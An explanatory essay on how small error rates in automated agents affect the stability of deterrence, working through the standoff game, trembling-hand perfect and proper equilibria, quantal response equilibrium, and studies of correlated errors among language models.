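# Small error rates and the stability of deterrence between automated agents

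## Deterrence, automated agents and the kinds of error

Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade another party to leave things as they are. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when economists and political scientists tried to work out how two nuclear powers could keep each other from attacking. The logic applies to any rivals who hold back because they expect retaliation, including states that could hack one another's power grids and firms that could start a price war. Some of these rivals now act partly through automated agents, which are programs that choose or carry out actions without a person approving each one. An agent may be a fixed rule, a learned policy or a language model, and all of these sometimes make mistakes. An unintended attack looks to its victim much like an intended one. The question is therefore how much error deterrence can withstand, and whether even a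 very low error rate is low enough.

### Threats, and why people automate them

According to *Deterrence theory* (2010), a review of the field, a deterrent threat works only if the potential attacker believes that the defender has effective forces, that these could do unacceptable harm, and that the defender would use them. The last condition is the main difficulty. Once an attack comes, deterrence has failed, and a defender who would rather give way than fight a ruinous war no longer has a reason to carry out the threat. A potential attacker who knows this will not be deterred. The political scientists Zagare and Kilgour conclude that a threat is credible only when carrying it out would be rational.

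In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling considered a way around the difficulty, in which the defender gives up the choice. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy gains nothing by guessing whether it wants to. Schelling retells an American diplomat's account of a 1959 meeting at which the Soviet premier, Khrushchev, warned that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling thought such performances were a poor basis for American policy, though he granted that they could impress.

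A computer can make the boast true. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed authority to launch to a lower-level official. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* why a state might automate further. A state that fears a first strike would kill its leaders wants a response that does not wait for them, and faster conventional war increases that fear. It may also want to give up its ability to back down so that others believe its threats.

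Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea about tied hands. They asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, and told a random part of each group that an automated system would launch if NATO intervened. The public was over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat, and the parliamentarians were nine points more likely to support backing down. But the parliamentarians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, so commitment alone cannot explain their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz suspect that uncertainty about what a machine would do made some of them cautious.

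American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*.

### The standoff game

Game theory describes when restraint is in each side's interest. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, and a *strategy* is the player's complete rule for what to do. A *best response* is a strategy that earns the highest payoff available against the other players' strategies. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, and nobody gains by changing alone. The equilibrium is *strict* if anyone who changed alone would do worse. These definitions don't require motives or feelings, so they apply to programs as well as people. A program's payoff can be whatever score its designer assigns.

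In the standoff game, two sides simultaneously choose whether to hold (refrain from attacking) or strike. Each cell gives side A's payoff, then side B's.

| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 1, 1 | −4, 0.5 |
| **A strikes** | 0.5, −4 | 0, 0 |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse the general form, which they call the "security dilemma". The lone striker's payoff is *g*, the first-strike advantage, and the victim's is −*l*, where *l* is the second-strike disadvantage. They require only that *g* be less than 1 and *l* more than 0. The values here, *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 4, are round numbers for illustration. Schelling (1958) considered the same predicament much earlier in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asking whether two rational players could end up attacking because each fears what the other fears.

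If B holds, A gets 1 by holding and 0.5 by striking, so A should hold. If B strikes, A gets −4 by holding and 0 by striking, so A should strike. The same reasoning applies to B, so both holding and both striking are strict equilibria. Both sides do better when both hold, but they may not reach that equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to strike should strike too.

The game has no separate move for retaliation, but one can read the 0.5 as what the lone striker keeps after the victim's surviving forces have hit back. If retaliation were so weak that *g* rose above 1, striking would be the best response to any move, and restraint would not be an equilibrium even without errors.

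In Chicken, the game of two drivers heading straight at each other, mutual conflict is the worst outcome for both, so the best response to a striker is to give way. A player may abandon restraint in the hope that the other will swerve. In the standoff game, the best response to a striker is to strike, so a player may abandon restraint out of fear of the other side.

### Kinds of error

A **malfunction** is an error of action, in which the agent does something other than what its strategy prescribes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models in which certain odd prompts set off anomalous responses. The *Playbook* calls this "pure malfunction" to distinguish it from misalignment, where a system works as built but towards the wrong ends. In the standoff game, a malfunctioning agent strikes when its strategy prescribes "hold".

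Other errors concern what an agent perceives. A **false alarm** occurs when a warning system mistakes restraint for an attack, as in Schelling's example from *The strategy of conflict* of a seagull mistaken for an attacking plane. A **missed attack** is the reverse. On 25 February 1991 an American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software fault that made the tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours. Schelling points out that, for a given budget, making the criteria stricter against one of these errors makes them looser against the other.

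A defender can also detect a real attack but blame the wrong party, which is called **misattribution**. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) imagine that someone steals the plans of a fighter jet from an American contractor's computers. The intrusion seems to come from China, but other actors could easily have made it look that way.

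Finally, an agent may perceive correctly and carry out its decision exactly, but still have **decided badly**. Such mistakes are likely to be more common when they reduce the agent's payoff less. In the standoff game, a player who strikes a side that is holding gets 0.5 less than it would by holding, while a player who holds against a striker gets 4 less than it would by striking. An agent that makes the less harmful mistake more often would therefore mistakenly strike during peace more often than it would mistakenly hold during war.

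The distinctions matter because who can fix an error, and who knows that it happened, depend on the kind of error. Acemoglu and Wolitzky count it as a misperception when a low-level commander acts more aggressively than his leaders wanted. Here it counts as a malfunction. The commander's own side may find out quickly that nobody ordered the attack, and could say so. After a false alarm, the side that strikes has the facts wrong and believes it is retaliating.

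### Independent and shared errors

Two errors are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. Two agents built on the same model and looking at the same ambiguous radar track probably do not err independently.

Whether shared errors are worse than independent ones depends on whether the harm requires both agents or systems to be wrong, or only one. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, work through two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, both beliefs are wrong 4% of the time and at least one is wrong 36% of the time. If the errors are fully shared, both figures are 20%. When a launch requires two warning systems to agree, a false launch needs both to be wrong, and at these rates fully shared errors make that five times as likely. But peace between two armed agents breaks down when either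 strikes by mistake, so sharing errors makes a breakdown less likely, though both sides then strike at once.

Beaumaster and Schrater also measured how often copies of one model err together. Three copies observed a teammate and inferred something hidden about it, such as which convention it was following. When they had evidence about the teammate, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 misread it 11% of the time, and all three misread the same one 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the joint rate would have been 0.15%. For the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, the individual error rate was 32% and the joint rate was 16%. The better model cut individual error by about two thirds but joint error by less than half.

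*N* agents whose errors have an average pairwise correlation ρ carry about as much information as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same small open model, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Between different model families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2.

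Buying models from different makers helps, but less than one might hope. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. That is more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models, although it rests on only 17 problems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on the same wrong answer, even when they come from different companies.

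*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) fairly cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on how one defines independence. Some problems are so hard that many models will fail on them without sharing a flaw. This distinction matters little to someone relying on two warning systems to check each other, since the systems fail together either way. A better reason for caution is that none of these tasks resembles watching for missiles, so the results probably carry over in direction but not in exact size.

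### From one decision to a year

Engineers tend to quote error rates per decision, while people living under a deterrent care about the chance of an accident this year. If an agent errs with probability *p* at each decision, independently each time, it gets through *N* decisions without error with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the error rate is one in a million, the chance of at least one error in a million decisions is 63%. A million decisions a year is one every 32 seconds, which is slow for a program. The chance is 9.5% at a hundred thousand decisions, and an error is almost certain at ten million. Reducing the yearly chance to 1% at a million decisions would require an error rate of about one in a hundred million.

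The formula assumes that errors arrive independently and at a steady rate. The Patriot's fault violated both assumptions, because it grew with running time and would have spoiled one track after another until someone restarted the system. For the same average rate, clustered errors make a year with no errors more likely, but the years that do have errors will have more of them on average.

An error rate of one in a million is also optimistic for today's language-model agents. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that, averaged over 16 models, unintended side effects occurred in 1.5% of runs in a plain setting and 20.0% in one that combined several hazards. The comparison is loose because a run contains many decisions and a side effect is different from a missile launch. Still, at 1.5% per run, the chance of at least one error reaches 63% after 66 runs.

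### Equilibrium, frequency and spread

A deterrent that sometimes errs raises three easily confused questions: whether restraint remains an equilibrium, how often accidents happen even if it does, and how far one accident spreads.

Restraint remains an equilibrium as long as neither side can do better by striking. If the other side strikes by mistake once in a million times, holding in the standoff game loses five millionths of a point on average, while striking gives up half a point. Holding is still the best response by a huge margin. The both-hold equilibrium is also trembling-hand perfect, meaning that it survives vanishingly rare mistakes.

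The same one-in-a-million error rate that leaves incentives unchanged still gives a 63% chance of at least one accident in a year of a million decisions. An accident can happen even if nobody wants a war or reasons badly about one. Several times during the Cold War, warning systems reported attacks that nobody had launched.

How far an accident spreads depends on how other agents respond, so testing each agent alone will not reveal it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists feedback loops and cascades among the failures that arise from interaction even when no single agent is at fault. The usual example is the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", to which automated trading contributed. Making errors rarer does not necessarily make their consequences rare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study rivals who meet repeatedly and cannot tell how the other side interpreted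 their last move. In this setting, a single misperception can begin a long conflict, and conflict between two sides that both prefer peace can remain likely even as the probability of misperception falls towards zero.

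## Theory: malfunctions, trembling-hand perfection and proper equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain by changing its plan while the others keep to theirs. If a threat succeeds, the defender never has to act on it, so making it does the defender no harm, and a Nash equilibrium can include a threat as ruinous as the defender likes. Malfunctions change this, because an agent that attacks by accident forces the other side to decide whether to carry out its threat.

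### A threat that one accident exposes

The standoff game has no separate move for retaliation, so this section uses a different game. The attacker first chooses whether to attack. If it does, the defender chooses whether to accept the loss or retaliate.

| Course of events | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker refrains | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker attacks, defender accepts | 1 | −2 |
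| Attacker attacks, defender retaliates | −10 | −10 |

Suppose the attacker plans to refrain and the defender plans to retaliate against any attack. The attacker would get −10 by attacking, so it should refrain. Because no attack comes, the defender gets 0 whatever it plans and has no reason to change. "Refrain, retaliate" is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Uncertain retaliation can also deter. If the defender retaliates with probability *r*, an attack earns (1 − *r*) − 10*r* on average, which is negative when *r* exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%.

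Now suppose the attacker's agent malfunctions and attacks once in a million times. When it does, a defender who retaliates gets −10 and one who accepts gets −2, so planning to retaliate is worse by eight millionths of a point on average. Nothing offsets this small loss, because the defender's plan doesn't affect its payoff in the other 999,999 cases. A defender who maximises its payoff will therefore plan to accept, and an attacker who works this out will attack on purpose. This holds even if the malfunction never happens, because the possibility of one is enough to make accepting the better plan.

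The economist Reinhard Selten objected to Nash equilibrium on these grounds in 1965, using a game much like the one in van Damme (2002), *Strategic equilibrium*. His first remedy, subgame perfection, required the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that is a game in its own right, whether or not play reaches it. This rules out the empty threat above, because the defender's decision after an attack is such a part. It does not help when a player has to move without knowing what has already happened, because one cannot then examine that player's decision in isolation. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, introduced a stronger concept for these cases and conceded that the earlier use of the word "perfect" had been "premature".

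### Trembling-hand perfection

The definition starts by turning the original game into a *perturbed game*. Whenever a player has to move, there is a small probability ε that the player suffers what Selten called "momentary insanity". An unspecified mechanism then picks the action, and every available action has some chance of coming up. A player who intends to choose action *c* with probability *s*(*c*) will actually choose it with probability

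(1 − ε) *s*(*c*) + ε σ(*c*),

where σ(*c*) is the chance that a mistake produces *c*. The tremble rate ε does not depend on what the player intended. Mistakes at different moves, or by different players, are independent of one another.

In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's intended strategy is a best response to what the other players will actually do, including their mistakes. The players cannot prevent the mistakes, but they know about them and plan accordingly.

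A set of strategies is a **trembling-hand perfect equilibrium** of the original game if it is the limit of equilibria of perturbed games as ε shrinks to zero and the mistakes vanish. An equivalent test, often easier to apply, is whether some sequence of strategies that give every action positive probability converges to the equilibrium, with each player's equilibrium strategy a best response to every member of the sequence. As van Damme stresses, one such sequence is enough, and the equilibrium may fail against all the others. Selten proved that every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has at least one perfect equilibrium.

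In every perturbed game of the sequential threat, the defender has to move with positive probability, and accepting then gives it 8 more than retaliating. The defender therefore always intends to accept. If it retaliates by mistake with probability δ, the attacker gets 1 − 11δ on average from attacking. This is positive for small δ, so the attacker intends to attack, and "attack, accept" is the only perfect equilibrium. A defender whose agent retaliated by mistake more than 9.1% of the time would deter the attack.

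Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, also interpret trembles as slight doubt about what the other players will do, so trembles need not be faults in a machine. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, links a version of perfect equilibrium to games with slightly altered payoffs and a small chance of meeting a "behavioral type", a player who follows a fixed rule whatever the payoffs. A state that does not know what rule its rival has programmed is in a similar position to a player in such a game.

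Such doubts can also make an otherwise empty threat credible, if they do not vanish. Selten later described a chain-store owner who faces a possible competitor in each of a series of towns and can either fight or share the market. Fighting in the last town is pointless, so the competitor there will enter whatever happened earlier. Fighting in the second-last town is therefore pointless too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first town. Few people find this convincing as advice. According to van Damme, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that the result changes if there is even a tiny probability that the owner really prefers fighting. While many towns remain, the owner always behaves as if it preferred fighting, and competitors stay out. A defender who faces a long series of attackers may therefore be able to sustain a threat that would be empty in a single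 encounter.

### Perfect deterrence theory

Zagare and Kilgour's *Perfect Deterrence* (2000) bases a general theory of conflict on Selten's requirement that players choose rationally at every point in a game, including points they may never reach. The theory was meant to fix a problem in earlier work, which Zagare describes in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*. Earlier theorists had often modelled nuclear rivalry as Chicken, in which mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. To explain why the superpowers had not fought, these theorists had to assume that each government was rational when it held back and irrational when it threatened mutual destruction.

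In perfect deterrence theory, a threat is *capable* if the threatened player prefers the status quo to the threat being carried out, and *credible* if the threatening player would rather carry it out than give way. The defender's threat in the game above is capable, since the attacker gets −10 if it is carried out and 0 under the status quo. It is not credible, since the defender gets −10 from carrying it out and −2 from giving way.

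Zagare argues that deterrence does not need credible threats, using a game with one more move. A challenger either leaves the status quo alone or makes a demand. The defender then concedes or resists, and if it resists, the challenger either backs down or holds firm, which leads to conflict. Suppose conflict is the worst outcome for both. The challenger will back down if the defender resists, so the defender will resist. The challenger prefers the status quo to backing down, so it makes no demand. Deterrence works even though neither side would willingly fight. If the challenger instead finds backing down worse than conflict, and the defender's preferences stay the same, the challenger will hold firm. The defender will therefore concede, so the challenger makes its demand.

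When deterrence succeeds in this game, it is also robust to accidents. If the challenger's agent issues a demand by mistake, the defender resists and the challenger backs down, because each response is in the interest of the player who makes it. Deterrence lacks this robustness when it relies on a threat that the player making it would regret carrying out.

The theory also implies that, beyond a certain point, making war more destructive does not improve deterrence and may make the threat of retaliation unbelievable. Zagare therefore favours "minimum deterrence", a threat destructive enough to deter but not so destructive that nobody would carry it out. In the sequential game, a milder response that left the attacker at −3 and the defender at −1.5 would meet this standard. The defender would prefer it to accepting a loss of 2, so "refrain, retaliate" would become trembling-hand perfect. However,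 the response would have to be more dependable, because the attacker would refrain only if it expected retaliation with probability above 25%, compared with 9.1% before. A defender could instead keep the harsher punishment and automate retaliation, so that it no longer had a choice.

Zagare reports that a statistical test by the political scientist Stephen Quackenbush found the theory's predictions "generally supported by the empirical record". That evidence concerns deliberate choices by states. The theory's models use subgame perfection and a related concept for players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and no player in them attacks by accident. The models rarely have a single equilibrium, and a peaceful one usually exists alongside others in which deterrence can break down, as in the standoff game.

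### Malfunction rates that do not vanish

Selten's refinement rules out neither the peaceful nor the violent equilibrium of the standoff game. Both equilibria are strict, so each side's best response has a strictly higher payoff than any alternative. Sufficiently rare trembles cannot eliminate that difference, which makes both equilibria trembling-hand perfect. The refinement also provides no threshold for how rare the trembles must be.

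Real agents have malfunction rates that stay above zero, so the size of the gaps matters. Suppose both sides intend to hold, but B's agent malfunctions and strikes with probability *p*. Side A gets (1 − *p*) − *lp* on average by holding and (1 − *p*)*g* by striking. Holding pays as long as

*p* < (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

The right-hand side is the **break-even error rate**. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 4 it is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%. If being struck first is much worse, with *l* = 99.5, it is only 0.5%. A larger first-strike advantage also lowers it:

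| First-strike advantage *g* | Break-even rate, *l* = 4 | Break-even rate, *l* = 99.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.1% |

A's own malfunctions do not appear in the formula. They make A strike regardless of what it intended, which narrows the gap in expected payoff between intending to strike and intending to hold back but does not change which is better. However, one unreliable agent is enough to end restraint on both sides. If B's agent malfunctions more often than the break-even rate, A should strike, even if its own agent never malfunctions. B can see this, so its best response is to strike too, even if it wants only peace.

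A's decision depends on its estimate of *p*, not the true value, so any suspicion that B intends to attack counts towards the same limit as malfunctions. If *g* = 0.5, *l* = 4 and A thinks there is an 8% chance that B intends to attack, holding is better for A only if B's agent malfunctions in less than about 3.4% of the cases where B intends to hold. Rivals who already suspect each other can therefore tolerate less error than the table shows.

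The period that *p* covers also matters. If both sides can reconsider before every action their agents take, *p* is the error rate per decision, and one in a million is far below every figure in the table. If a side must instead choose between striking now and living with its rival's agent for a year, and the payoffs describe the whole year, *p* is the chance of at least one malfunction during that year. At a million independent decisions a year, a yearly chance of 11.1% corresponds to an error rate of roughly one in 8.5 million per decision, and a yearly chance of 0.5% to roughly one in 200 million. An error rate of one in a million per decision exceeds both, so it would give a side reason to attack deliberately.

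Selten assumes that trembles are independent, which is doubtful for two agents built on the same model. In this game, shared malfunctions make holding easier to sustain than independent ones do. If one fault always makes both agents strike together, A gets 0 when the fault occurs, whatever it intended, and otherwise gets 1 by holding and 0.5 by striking. A therefore does better by intending to hold at any error rate below 1. The fault still causes a war whenever it occurs, but the risk of it no longer gives either side a reason to start one.

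Upsetting the violent equilibrium takes a much higher error rate than upsetting the peaceful one. If both sides intend to strike, but B's agent fails to do so with probability *q*, A should still strike unless *q* exceeds *l* / (1 − *g* + *l*), which is 88.9% when *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 4. Occasional weapon failures will therefore not restore peace between two sides that expect attack.

### Two agencies that may attack each other

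In one published example with automated agents, even vanishingly small trembles rule out mutual restraint. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) imagine two governments whose security agencies each let an algorithm decide whether to launch a cyberattack on the other. If both attack, both suffer some damage, mainly because they have to keep upgrading their defences. A lone attacker never gains much, but its victim suffers a lot more. Mutual attack and mutual restraint are both Nash equilibria, but only mutual attack is trembling-hand perfect.

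Not attacking is *weakly dominated*, meaning it is never better than attacking and is sometimes worse. It is also a best response to a rival that holds back, so the two actions must earn the same payoff against such a rival. This corresponds to a standoff game with *g* = 1, where the break-even rate is zero. Any chance that the rival will attack by mistake therefore makes attacking the better choice.

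The result depends on the exact tie. Suppose attacking a peaceful rival left the attacker slightly worse off, so that *g* was 0.99, with *l* = 4. Mutual restraint would then be a strict equilibrium and would pass Selten's test. But the break-even rate would be only 0.25%, so restraint would be nearly as precarious as before. For predicting whether two real agents will leave each other alone, the break-even rate is more useful than knowing whether the equilibrium is perfect.

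### Mutual alert and the cost of mistakes

Perfection requires only one favourable pattern of trembles, so an equilibrium can pass the test even if it depends on a strange pattern. Roger Myerson proposed a stricter test in 1978 and illustrated it with a game of three actions, which can represent standing down, going on high alert and striking. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, gives the payoffs, which are the same for both players in every cell.

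| | Stand down | High alert | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stand down** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **High alert** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **Strike** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

The players have no conflict of interest, and both do best if both stand down. But mutual alert is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player whose opponent is on alert gets 0 whether it stands down or stays on alert. If striking were impossible, trembles would break this tie. The opponent might stand down by accident, and a player who had also stood down would then get 1, so mutual alert would not be trembling-hand perfect.

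The option to strike changes this even though striking never does better than staying on alert. Being on alert softens the blow of an accidental strike, from −9 to −7. Suppose the other side intends to stay on alert but stands down by accident with probability *a* and strikes by accident with probability *b*. Standing down then earns *a* − 9*b* on average, and staying on alert earns −7*b*. Alert is at least as good when

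*b* ≥ *a*/2,

that is, when accidental strikes are at least half as likely as accidental standing down. If both mistakes are equally likely, the condition holds, so mutual alert is trembling-hand perfect. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, use the example to show how perfection can miss what seems the obvious solution.

The incentive to stay on alert depends only on the ratio of the two error rates, so making both mistakes a thousand times rarer would not change it. Each side stays on alert because the other does, not because standing down is inherently dangerous. If the other side intended to stand down and its only mistakes were accidental strikes, standing down would be the better choice unless those strikes happened more than one time in three.

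Myerson's **proper equilibrium** excludes this outcome by limiting how likely each tremble can be. In an *ε-proper* equilibrium, players choose every action with positive probability. If one action earns a player less than another, the player chooses the worse action at most ε times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper equilibria as ε goes to zero. With three actions that have different payoffs, the best therefore has probability near 1, the next best at most about ε and the worst at most about ε².

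Against a side on high alert, striking earns about −7 and standing down about 0. Properness therefore requires accidental strikes to be at most ε times as common as accidental standing down. Once ε is below one half, standing down is better than staying on alert, so mutual high alert is not a proper equilibrium. Mutual standing down is the only one. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, and Myerson proved that every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium.

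### Which mistakes to plan for

The outcome of the alert game depends on whether costlier mistakes are rarer. Van Damme reports that Myerson expected them to be, because players will put more effort into preventing severe mistakes. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that the usual account of trembles does not justify this, since the players in it do nothing to control their errors. Harsanyi and Selten, by contrast, developed a version of perfection in which all mistakes are equally likely, and under that assumption both sides stay on alert.

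Software faults often look more like Harsanyi and Selten's mistakes than Myerson's. The Patriot's tracking error depended on how long the battery had been running, not on how many people were in the barracks. A corrupted instruction may turn "stay on alert" into "strike" as easily as into "stand down". Designers can make the first error rarer than the second, for instance by requiring a separate confirmation before a strike but not before standing down. Myerson's argument that players try harder to avoid worse mistakes then fits the designers, even if it fits the program poorly. It may fit a trained policy better, because training can penalise more serious mistakes more heavily and so make them rarer, at least in situations like those the policy was trained on.

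A further difficulty is that proper equilibrium ranks a player's mistakes only by how much they reduce that player's own payoff. In the standoff game, a side that strikes a peaceful rival by mistake loses 0.5, while its victim falls from 1 to −4. An agent that takes great care over mistakes that hurt itself could still make this one fairly often. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* broadens Myerson's idea by comparing mistakes across players, so that everyone regards any mistake that doesn't reduce its maker's payoff as more likely than any mistake that does, even when different players make them. This adds nothing with only two players, but it would matter in a rivalry among three.

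Players who move more than once must also decide whether to plan for their own later mistakes. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a game by Jean-François Mertens in which two players agree on what should be done and vote on who should do it. If they ignore their own possible errors, both vote for themselves. In Selten's perfect equilibrium, at least one must vote for the other with certainty, since at least one of them is no more reliable than the other. Van Damme proposed an alternative, quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for other players' mistakes but not their own. Many theorists prefer it, partly because perfect equilibrium can admit dominated strategies in games with several moves, as Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*. There is a case for using Selten's concept for automated agents, because two allies choosing whose system should control a shared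 weapon ought to take account of how often each system fails, including their own.

When the pattern of trembles is unknown, the most cautious approach is to require robustness against every pattern. An equilibrium is **strictly perfect** if, for every pattern of vanishing trembles, the perturbed games have equilibria that converge to it. Kim (2014), in *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria*, traces the idea to Akira Okada, who in 1981 thought the choice of any particular pattern arbitrary. Some theorists call such equilibria "truly perfect", but Kim uses that name for a stronger condition that implies both strict perfection and properness.

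Mutual alert fails this test because it breaks down whenever accidental standing down is more than twice as common as accidental strikes. Mutual standing down and both equilibria of the standoff game pass because they are strict. Since some games have no strictly perfect equilibrium, Kohlberg and Mertens looked instead for sets of equilibria that are stable as a group, meaning that every slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium near the set. Both concepts cover only trembles that shrink to zero, so neither guarantees stability when an agent malfunctions 1% of the time in a game with a break-even rate of 0.5%.

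### Finding and checking refined equilibria

The games so far are small enough to solve by hand. Larger ones need a computer, and Anagnostides and colleagues examined how hard the calculation is. Finding a perfect or proper equilibrium is, for the most part, no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. They proved that this extends to pure strategies (those without deliberate randomisation) in *potential games*, where a single function changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Games in which all players have the same payoffs, such as the alert game, are the simplest kind.

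Checking whether a given equilibrium is perfect can be much harder than finding a perfect one. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that checking a pure strategy profile is NP-hard even with three players who have identical payoffs, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Finding is easier because any perfect equilibrium will do, and in a small game with identical payoffs it is enough to pick the best outcome of the perturbed game. Someone who inherits agents already playing an equilibrium has to check that particular one.

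With two players the problem is manageable, because an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy, and a computer can check this quickly. With three or more players it becomes difficult, and simulating the game with small trembles to see where the agents settle is not a reliable substitute for an exact check. Anagnostides and colleagues constructed three-player games, with identical payoffs and randomised strategies, in which an equilibrium with trembles as small as 1/2^(2^*n*) can still be far from any exact perfect equilibrium. Here *n* grows with the size of the game, and at *n* = 10 the tremble rate is already below 10^−308. These are worst cases built for a proof, and ordinary games may behave much better. But a simulation in which agents err once in a million times shows what happens at that error rate, and may reveal little about the limit in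 Selten's definition.

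## Theory: errors that depend on the stakes, and quantal response

Trembling-hand perfection and proper equilibrium concern mistakes that become vanishingly rare. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* to predict what players do when errors of judgement persist.

### Choosing with errors

Suppose an agent estimates the payoff of each action, with a random error in each estimate, and takes the action that looks best. It will rarely choose wrongly when one action is far better, but often when two are nearly equal. If the errors follow a standard distribution called the extreme value distribution, the probability of striking in the standoff game is

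1 / (1 + e^(λ(*H* − *S*))),

where *H* and *S* are the expected payoffs from holding and striking. This is the *logit* formula, and λ is the agent's precision. At λ = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as λ grows it almost always takes the better action. At λ = 4, an agent facing a rival that always holds would strike 11.9% of the time, because the mistake costs only 0.5. Facing a rival that always strikes, it would hold about once in nine million decisions, because that mistake costs 4.

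A language model picks each word using a formula of the same form, in which the "temperature" setting corresponds to 1/λ. But the formula uses scores for words, not expected payoffs from actions, so lowering the temperature does not necessarily reduce the model's strategic errors.

*H* and *S* depend on how often the rival strikes, including by mistake. In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent correctly expects the other's error rate and errs at the rate the formula gives.

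QRE also applies when errors are common, so it is not a refinement of Nash equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that in some games it can then be arbitrarily far from the Nash equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give the example of two firms that each choose a price between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sells one unit, and the other has to match that price and sells only 0.8 units. Each firm wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 60. In the logit QRE, the average price is 128. A firm that expects its rival to err upwards loses less by charging more itself, which makes high prices even more likely. Errors therefore support restraint in this game, although they undermine it in the standoff game.

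### How restraint collapses

If the other side strikes with probability *s*, holding earns 1 − 5*s* on average and striking earns 0.5(1 − *s*). The difference is 0.5 − 4.5*s*. When both sides have the same precision and strike equally often, the logit formula requires

ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) = λ(0.5 − 4.5*s*).

There is always one solution in which both sides strike more than half the time, and above λ = 2 they strike at least 99.96% of the time. Two more solutions appear when λ exceeds about 9.45. The one with the lower strike rate is a peaceful equilibrium, in which each side strikes only occasionally. The one with the higher rate is a tipping point. If each side expects the other to strike more often than this, their responses move them towards war, and if each expects fewer strikes, towards peace.

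| Precision λ | Strike rate against a side that never strikes | Strike rate in the peaceful equilibrium | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.1% | none | none |
| 9.5 | 0.86% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.67% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 12 | 0.25% | 0.29% | 6.0% |
| 15 | 0.055% | 0.057% | 7.4% |
| 20 | 0.0045% | 0.0046% | 8.5% |

At λ = 9, an agent that expected no strikes would strike 1.1% of the time. Its rival, expecting this, finds holding slightly less attractive and strikes 1.7% of the time. If the two keep adjusting to each other, the rate rises to 2.2%, 2.6%, 3.1%, 3.7%, 4.8%, 7.2% and 17%, and then jumps to 92%, even though neither side's preferences change.

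The peaceful equilibrium disappears when its strike rate reaches about 2.4%, compared with 0.9% if one ignores the feedback. At that point, a side still earns 0.39 more by holding than by striking. The break-even error rate of 11.1% assumes that a side always takes the better action, even when it is only slightly better. Here restraint fails at a much lower error rate because mistakes become more frequent as the advantage of holding shrinks.

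Goeree and colleagues found the same pattern in a game where two players each choose high or low effort and the lower effort determines what both receive. The equilibrium with high effort can vanish when precision is too low, and high effort is harder to sustain with more players. Peace in the standoff game is also harder to sustain with more players. If a strike by any one rival does the same damage as in the two-agent game, the minimum λ for peace rises from 9.45 with two agents to 11.2 with three and 14.8 with ten.

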